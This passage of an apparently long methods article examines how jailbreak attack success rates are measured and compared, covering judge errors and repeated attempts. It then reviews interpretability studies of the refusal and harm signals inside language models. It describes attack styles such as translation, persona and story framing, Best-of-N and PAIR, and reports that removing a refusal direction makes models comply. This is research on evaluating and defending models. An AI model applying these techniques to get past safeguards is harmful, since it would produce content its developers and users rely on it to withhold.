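Here P is a harmful request drawn at random from the distribution of goals, τ is the rewriting and L is the model, so L(τ(P)) is the model's answer to the rewritten request. The function s is an ideal judge that returns 1 if the answer meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. Testers have no ideal judge and only a limited list of requests, so the observed rate is the share of answers to those requests that a real judge, J, counts as successes.

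### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means comparing the two true rates would support the conclusion the tester wants to draw. Measurement validity means each observed rate accurately measures its true rate.

Success rates for original and rewritten probes don't have to estimate exactly the same quantity to be comparable. A tester who wants to know how much paraphrasing helps someone get a fake café review should compare sets that differ in wording but share the same goals, success criteria and number of attempts. Comparing requests for fake café reviews with requests for fake dentist reviews is harder to justify, because one set may just be worded more bluntly. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject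 and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of actual user requests, because the rates would then show how often the model helps with each kind of fake review in practice.

A common threat to validity is a request that is labeled harmful but isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than requests to do it. Rewriting those questions as real requests might lower the success rate and improve the test.

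Using the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because a developer may have trained the model on the test in between. A valid comparison can also require different materials. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the same definition of toxic speech for both.

### How judge error creates a difference

The same judge can make one of two equally unsafe systems look worse by making different errors on each system's answers, as in an example from Chouldechova and colleagues.

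| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge counts (true-positive rate) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes (false-positive rate) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected observed rate | 46% | 60% |

The expected observed rate is the real successes that the judge counts plus the failures that it miscounts:

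observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When half the attacks on each system truly succeed, the measured attack success rate, which counts the judge's true and false positives, is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and 84% of failed ones on system A, and 90% and 70% on system B, so its accuracy is 80% on both. Reporting only that accuracy would therefore hide the cause of the 14-point gap.

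Rewriting can have the same effect on a single model. Suppose the true attack success rate is 20% for both the original probes and a version set in a story. The judge detects 90% of real successes in both, but it wrongly counts 5% of failed original probes and 25% of failed story probes as successes, because harmless fiction can sound harmful. The observed success rates would be 22% for the original probes and 38% for the story version.

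In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small models and translated the answers back into English. Searching the answers for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight kinds of attack. Using a model to score whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. When the researchers read 50 selected answers from one model, they found that 31 were just the request translated back into English. The translated probes had often tested translation instead, and the search for refusal phrases counted the resulting translations as successful attacks.

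*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for a wider range of attacks. The study collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers from this collection, other judges often performed close to chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. Their accuracy may be higher on ordinary answers, because the collection leaves out the many refusals that the first judge had correctly passed. A judge's false positives can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters in a request and tries again, had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful.

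If a tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the story version, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20. But the correction works only if the error rates were measured on answers like those in the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones in a set labelled by people. At those rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. In the full benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of answers to attacks, so the correction would give an impossible true rate of −42%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than those in the full benchmark. A tester who rewrites probes therefore needs human labels for answers to both versions, including answers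 that the judge did not flag.

### When the judge's instructions change

A tester who adapts a probe to another language or kind of harm may also have to rewrite the judge's instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether rewording alone changes verdicts. They gave AI judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each new version meant the same as the original.

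Judges sometimes change their verdicts even with identical instructions, so the researchers subtracted the rate of those changes from the share of verdicts that changed. The remainder was 7.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. It was not significant for GPT-5.4 mini, and a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess. Moving exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek, at 9.1 points.

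To check that the judges were reading the policy, the researchers also replaced a strict version with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about equally strongly to real and meaningless changes in the policy. Their figures contradict this, because the real change altered several times as many verdicts as the meaningless ones did.

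They also report that, among the four smaller judges, 18% to 43% of changed verdicts occurred in clear-cut cases when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. These percentages include changes due to rerun noise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 31%, although rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the same instructions did.

An effect of a few points is much smaller than the 93-point gap between Nguyen and colleagues' scoring methods, but it could explain a small difference between original and rewritten probes. To check, a tester can have the judge score the same stored answers under both sets of instructions. If the verdicts differ more than they do when the judge scores the answers twice under the same instructions, part of the difference between the probes comes from the instructions.

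### Counting the best of several attempts

An attack success rate often counts the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five paraphrases succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A tester who compared this with the original probe's 10% might conclude that paraphrasing had quadrupled the risk, although each paraphrase was no more effective than the original.

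The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the paraphrases succeed independently. If five paraphrases each succeed on 10% of requests, the combined rate is 10% when they all succeed on the same requests and 50% when no two succeed on the same request. Real wordings overlap a good deal. GPT-4o-mini's average failure rate over Zhou and colleagues' five wordings was 8.8%. Independent failures would have given a combined rate of about 37%, but the actual rate was 16.8%.

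The chance of success also varies between requests. Suppose that, at one randomness setting, a model always grants 20 of 100 requests and never grants the other 80. At another setting, it has a 20% chance of granting each request on each attempt. The average success rate for a single attempt is 20% at both settings. With 49 attempts per request, the share of requests granted at least once is still 20% at the first setting but nearly 100% at the second. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation between requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1.

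Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they ran 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of many settings. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

The experiment was designed to examine a claim by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older attack, GCG. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and chose the most promising. GCG searched for a string of characters to add to the request, then collected one answer. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The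 two rates therefore don't show which attack works better.

Repeating a request unchanged can work about as well as a sophisticated rewrite. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study and sent each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The five-point difference isn't reliable, because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests weren't really harmful. Even so, a tester who allows 50 rewrites of a request should also allow 50 attempts with the original wording.

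Nguyen and colleagues' results support this advice. None of their 50 original requests succeeded against Llama 2 on a single attempt. With 100 attempts each, their stricter judge counted a success for 50% of the requests, while one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. The search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent answers as successes. More attempts give the model more chances to fail, but they also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100.

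Changing the number of attempts can also reverse how attacks rank. Against the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found a 64% success rate for an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using up to 25 answers. An attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story scored 32% with one answer. When both could use up to five answers, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

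A tester could instead require every attempt to succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes for measuring how consistently an attack works. If each of five independent attempts has a 60% chance of success, the attack success rate is 99% when one success is enough and 8% when all five must succeed. The lower figure measures the attack's reliability, but it would be a poor measure of safety when a single harmful answer can do damage.

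### Attacks tuned on another model

Testers find many attacks by searching. A tester might write 50 paraphrases of the café request, try them on model A and keep the one that succeeds most often. Using that paraphrase on model B shows how well an attack on A carries over to B, but not how B would fare against someone who had searched for B's weaknesses. In these invented results, the tester searches separately on each model and then tries both winning paraphrases on new requests.

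| | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase chosen on A | 60% | 20% |
| Paraphrase chosen on B | 25% | 55% |

The two models are about equally vulnerable when each is tested with the paraphrase chosen on it, but a tester who had only the top row would conclude that B is much safer. The relevant comparison depends on the attacker. Someone who can send B unlimited requests can search on B directly, while someone B's developer would quickly block may have to prepare the attack on another model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that an attack's success on a second model depends on its strength against the first and on how similarly the two models represent text. A low success rate on B may therefore mean only that B represents text differently from A.

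Testing on new requests also matters in this design, because the best result of a search is partly luck. Suppose all 50 paraphrases have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 20 requests. If the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one paraphrase succeeds on 25% or more of its requests. That paraphrase's success rate would probably fall towards 10% on new requests, even against the same model.

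The same problem arises when testers rewrite only the probes that succeeded, which makes the rewrites seem weaker, or only those that a model refused, which makes the rewrites seem stronger. Rerunning the original probes as a control shows how much of the change comes from selection.

### The case for a fixed protocol

Maple and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but still report attack success rates, because the measure is widely used and easy to interpret. They give eight open models the same 264 harmful requests, both unchanged and rewritten as attacks, and use the same settings and judge throughout. Across 11 attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

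Testing the unchanged requests as well shows how much the attacks changed the models' answers. The attack success rates for violent crimes and sexual content were almost the same, at 16.67% and 17.67%. The unchanged requests got unsafe answers 1.56% of the time for violent crimes and 20.31% of the time for sexual content, so the attacks greatly weakened the models' refusals on violent crimes and slightly lowered the rate of unsafe answers on sexual content.

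A fixed judge also helps if it makes the same errors on both versions. The judge's false positives then partly cancel, and the expected difference between the observed rates is:

(TPR − FPR) × (true difference)

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on both versions. If the true attack success rate rises from 10% to 30%, the observed rate will rise from 36% to 48%. The observed increase is 12 points instead of 20, but it is in the right direction. Ratios are less reliable. Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and they give the worst grade, Poor, to a ratio of three or more. With the same hypothetical judge, true unsafe rates of 40% for a model and 10% for the reference would be observed as 54% and 36%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 1.5, and the grade would improve from Poor to Fair.

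Maple and colleagues exclude any model that helped create or tune the attacks, since it would be at a disadvantage. They discovered one exception, Qwen2.5-7B, after running the tests. It had helped generate prompts for one attack and choose settings for others, so its measured increase under attack may be too large. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how a model would do against someone who searched for its particular weaknesses.

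With a fixed protocol, three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to rewritten attacks than to the unchanged requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to interpret them, or the judge may have failed to decode the answers. Testing whether each model can carry out harmless requests rewritten in the same way would help separate the first two explanations.

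The average increase under attack was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark and 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as evidence that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions. Measuring progress would require running the same requests and attacks on old and new models and having the same judge assess all the answers.

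## Whether different wordings act on the same refusal mechanism inside a model

A fair comparison of attack success rates can show that two wordings of a request succeed equally often, but not whether they succeed for the same reason. Suppose a model writes the fake café review 12 times out of 20 when the request is in slang, and 12 times out of 20 when it is part of a story. The slang may obscure that the user never ate there, while the story may leave that obvious but make the model less likely to refuse. Factor analyses of model responses can't reveal this difference either, because they only show which failures occur together. To find it, researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations.

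### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long.

A direction is a pattern of change in a model's activations. To find one, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. In an invented model with only two numbers per token, the averages might be (7, 2) for harmful requests and (3, 2) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new request with activations of (6, 9) would look harmful on this measure, because 6 is closer to 7 than to 3.

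Such a signal might accompany refusals without causing them, so researchers also strengthen or weaken it and observe how the model responds. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction in each of several chat models strongly affected refusal. Removing that direction led the models to grant harmful requests, and strengthening it led them to refuse harmless ones.

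One direction can mix several signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them by rewriting the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to mentions of weapons, for example. Researchers usually label features from the text that activates them most, so a label can be wrong.

### Missing the harm and failing to refuse

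In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which includes formatting added by software. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that a model granted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model granted. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

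To check that harm and refusal are separate signals, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that a model that answers "No" has not refused to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal signal may simply trigger words typical of refusals rather than represent a decision to decline.

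The right fix for a weakness depends on why the paraphrase worked. If the model doesn't represent the paraphrased request as harmful, the developer needs to train it to recognise more ways of asking for a fake review. If the model represents the harm but complies anyway, training it on more of these requests may not help.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both failures, and a mixture of the two, in jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. A plain harmful request produced strong harm and refusal signals before the model began to answer.

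| Kind of rewriting | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The model's compliance with the reworded requests is puzzling because its refusal signal was strong. A strong signal at one point in the calculation evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. The harm and refusal directions were almost indistinguishable at layer 12 but clearly separate at layer 27, so a researcher who looked only at layer 12 could not have told the failures apart.

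Chua and colleagues then trained models to produce the two signals together, before and during an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell to less than a quarter of its original level, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests. This is consistent with the jailbreaks exploiting a common gap between recognising harm and refusing. But the training also included examples of written refusals, which could account for some of the improvement.

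### Harmful requests that look harmless

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tracked both signals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of disguised and plain requests.

They began with features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal, then estimated, separately for seven kinds of harm, how much each feature influenced whether the answer started like a refusal. They labeled the features that were influential for all seven kinds "refusal" features (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and those that were influential for only some kinds "harm" features. This method could mislabel a feature for harmfulness in general as a "refusal" feature, because it would be influential for all seven kinds.

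The harm features seem to help activate the refusal features. Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a much larger random set of features reduced it by only 5% and 19%.

Yeo and colleagues then took harmful requests phrased to look harmless and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm explicit. The table shows how much lower the activity was for the disguised requests than for the explicit rewrites.

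| Response to the disguised version | Gemma, refusal features | Gemma, harm features | Llama, refusal features | Llama, harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 73% | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| No harmful answer | 18% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

When the disguise worked on Llama, the harm features were nearly as active as before, but the refusal features were much less active. Llama therefore seems to have represented the harm without refusing. In Gemma, activity fell sharply in both sets of features, which suggests that the disguise also hid some of the harm. The same style of rewriting may therefore exploit different weaknesses in different models.

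The refusal features fell so much partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. For the successful disguises, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. Gemma refused only 38% of the plain versions and Llama 42%, so the results leave out most of the requests. The harm features are more informative because the selection did not depend on them directly. But most of the change in Gemma's harm features came in the formatting just before the answer, where these features may also influence refusal directly.

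A weaker harm signal does not necessarily mean a more successful attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) found that poems and distracting extra tasks tended to reduce the signal most, but other jailbreaks succeeded more often.

### A refusal direction shared between languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence of a shared mechanism in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, and found that the refusal directions they calculated for each language were nearly parallel. Removing the English direction made models comply with more harmful requests in every language, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had similar effects. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced harmful answers to almost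 none in most languages. In Yoruba, however, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered the share of requests it complied with only from 58% to 28%.

Failure rates varied widely despite the shared direction. The table shows the share of 572 harmful requests that two of the models complied with, without any change to their activations. It also shows how cleanly the models' activations separated harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation.

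| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, granted | Llama, separation | Gemma 2 9B, granted | Gemma, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Wang and colleagues argue that models fail more often in languages other than English because they separate harmful and harmless requests less clearly. Gemma's results fit this perfectly, but Llama's do not. Outside English, Llama's separation score was lowest in German, where it granted the fewest requests, and highest in Yoruba, where it granted the most. The researchers suggest that harmful Yoruba requests closely resemble one another, which raises the score even though the model separates them poorly from harmless ones. If so, the score doesn't reliably measure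 how well a model separates the two.

Parallel directions also do not explain why a request fails to trigger refusal. For each language, the researchers discarded harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse before calculating the direction, so the directions describe what happens when a model does refuse. A Korean request and a Thai one could both fail to trigger the shared mechanism, one because the translation is vague and the other because the model does not recognise a slang term.

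### More than one direction

Other studies have found that refusal involves several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Mixtures of the directions in a set also affected refusal.

Directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers combine them. When the researchers removed one, another sometimes became weaker. They therefore looked for directions that could be removed with almost no change in the others' strength, and still found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests that their effects only partly overlap.

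Even so, ordinary paraphrases may all act on the same direction. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that software could design text to weaken one of the directions, and this text got past Gemma's refusals 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but a tester's rewording of the café request might not.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, provide more direct evidence about wording. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several kinds of jailbreak and examined how its activations changed. One main direction of change predicted refusal, while smaller ones responded to particular styles. One of these was sensitive to words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. A third responded to imaginary scenarios with an instruction to begin with a cheerful agreement. When they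 removed this third direction, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks of that style, known as PAIR, but still refused the other kinds.

Part of what the model had learned was therefore specific to one style of request. Before the extra training, PAIR succeeded 82% of the time, and rewrites that avoided words linked to refusal succeeded 77%. After training with 160 examples of each, the rates fell to 5% and 30%, so the same training was less effective against the second kind of rewrite. But the researchers had trained the model on these particular jailbreaks, so a commercial model may not have the same style-specific directions.

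These findings may be compatible with a single shared direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions with missing information. The categories' directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet strengthening any of them made Gemma 2 9B refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse. The researchers also found a core of features common to all the categories and others specific to a topic or style. They conclude that the choice of direction mainly affects how a model refuses, not whether it does.

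The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence than the shared features, because at the strength used, Gemma also refused at least 93% of harmless requests. When a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions are hard to detect.

### What a shared mechanism can't establish

Two probes can act on the same mechanism but differ in how hard they are to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever its harm signal is above 5. The café request produces a signal of 8 in English, 5.5 in Spanish and 4 in slang. The model refuses the first two and grants the third, although the same signal determines all three decisions. The tester still needs failure rates to compare the probes' difficulty.

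An identified feature may also be only part of the cause of a refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for features whose removal made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Many of the features they found, including 77 of Llama's 110, were inactive on prompts where they appeared to matter. When these inactive features were left in place, the intervention failed on many requests, probably because they become active and take over when other features are removed. A tester who recorded only the active features would miss them.

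All these studies use models with downloadable weights, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed models. Most have 2 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), although Chua and colleagues also tested versions with 70 and 72 billion. Results from these older, relatively small models may not apply to the strongest current ones. Developers could run similar tests on their own models.

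### An experiment with original and rewritten pairs

A tester could look for a shared weakness by measuring the harm and refusal signals for both versions of each probe. Slang or a story may change the activations whether or not the request is harmful, so each version again needs a matching harmless request. In this example, that request comes from someone who has eaten at the café. The tester would then subtract the harmless request's signals from the harmful request's signals. These invented results show what the tester might find.

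| Version | Difference in harm signal | Difference in refusal signal | Fake reviews written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 5 | 10% |
| Slang | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Story | 6 | 1 | 60% |

The slang and the story produce the same failure rate, but the slang hides the harm from the model, while the story weakens refusal after the model has represented the harm. To test this explanation, the tester could raise the harm signal for the slang request to the level the original wording produces. If refusals returned, that would be evidence that the missing signal caused the failure. For the story, the tester would raise the refusal signal instead. The model should still write honest reviews after either change. If it doesn't, the change may have made it refuse everything. Random changes of the same size would provide another control.

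After checking that each rewrite preserves the original intent, the tester should identify the signals using a separate set of requests and choose in advance which layers and tokens to measure. The tester should also confirm that the harm signal distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in every wording. Measuring the signals during the answer would show whether the model represents the harm too late to prevent compliance. The analysis should include every valid pair, whether or not the model refused the original, to avoid the selection problem in Yeo and colleagues' study.

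The strongest evidence of a shared weakness would be if two rewrites weakened the same signal on the same requests, and restoring it brought back refusals for both. The tester would need to repeat the experiment on models from several developers, since Gemma and Llama responded differently to disguised requests. If restoring the signals made no difference, the cause would remain unknown, even if both had fallen in every failed attempt.
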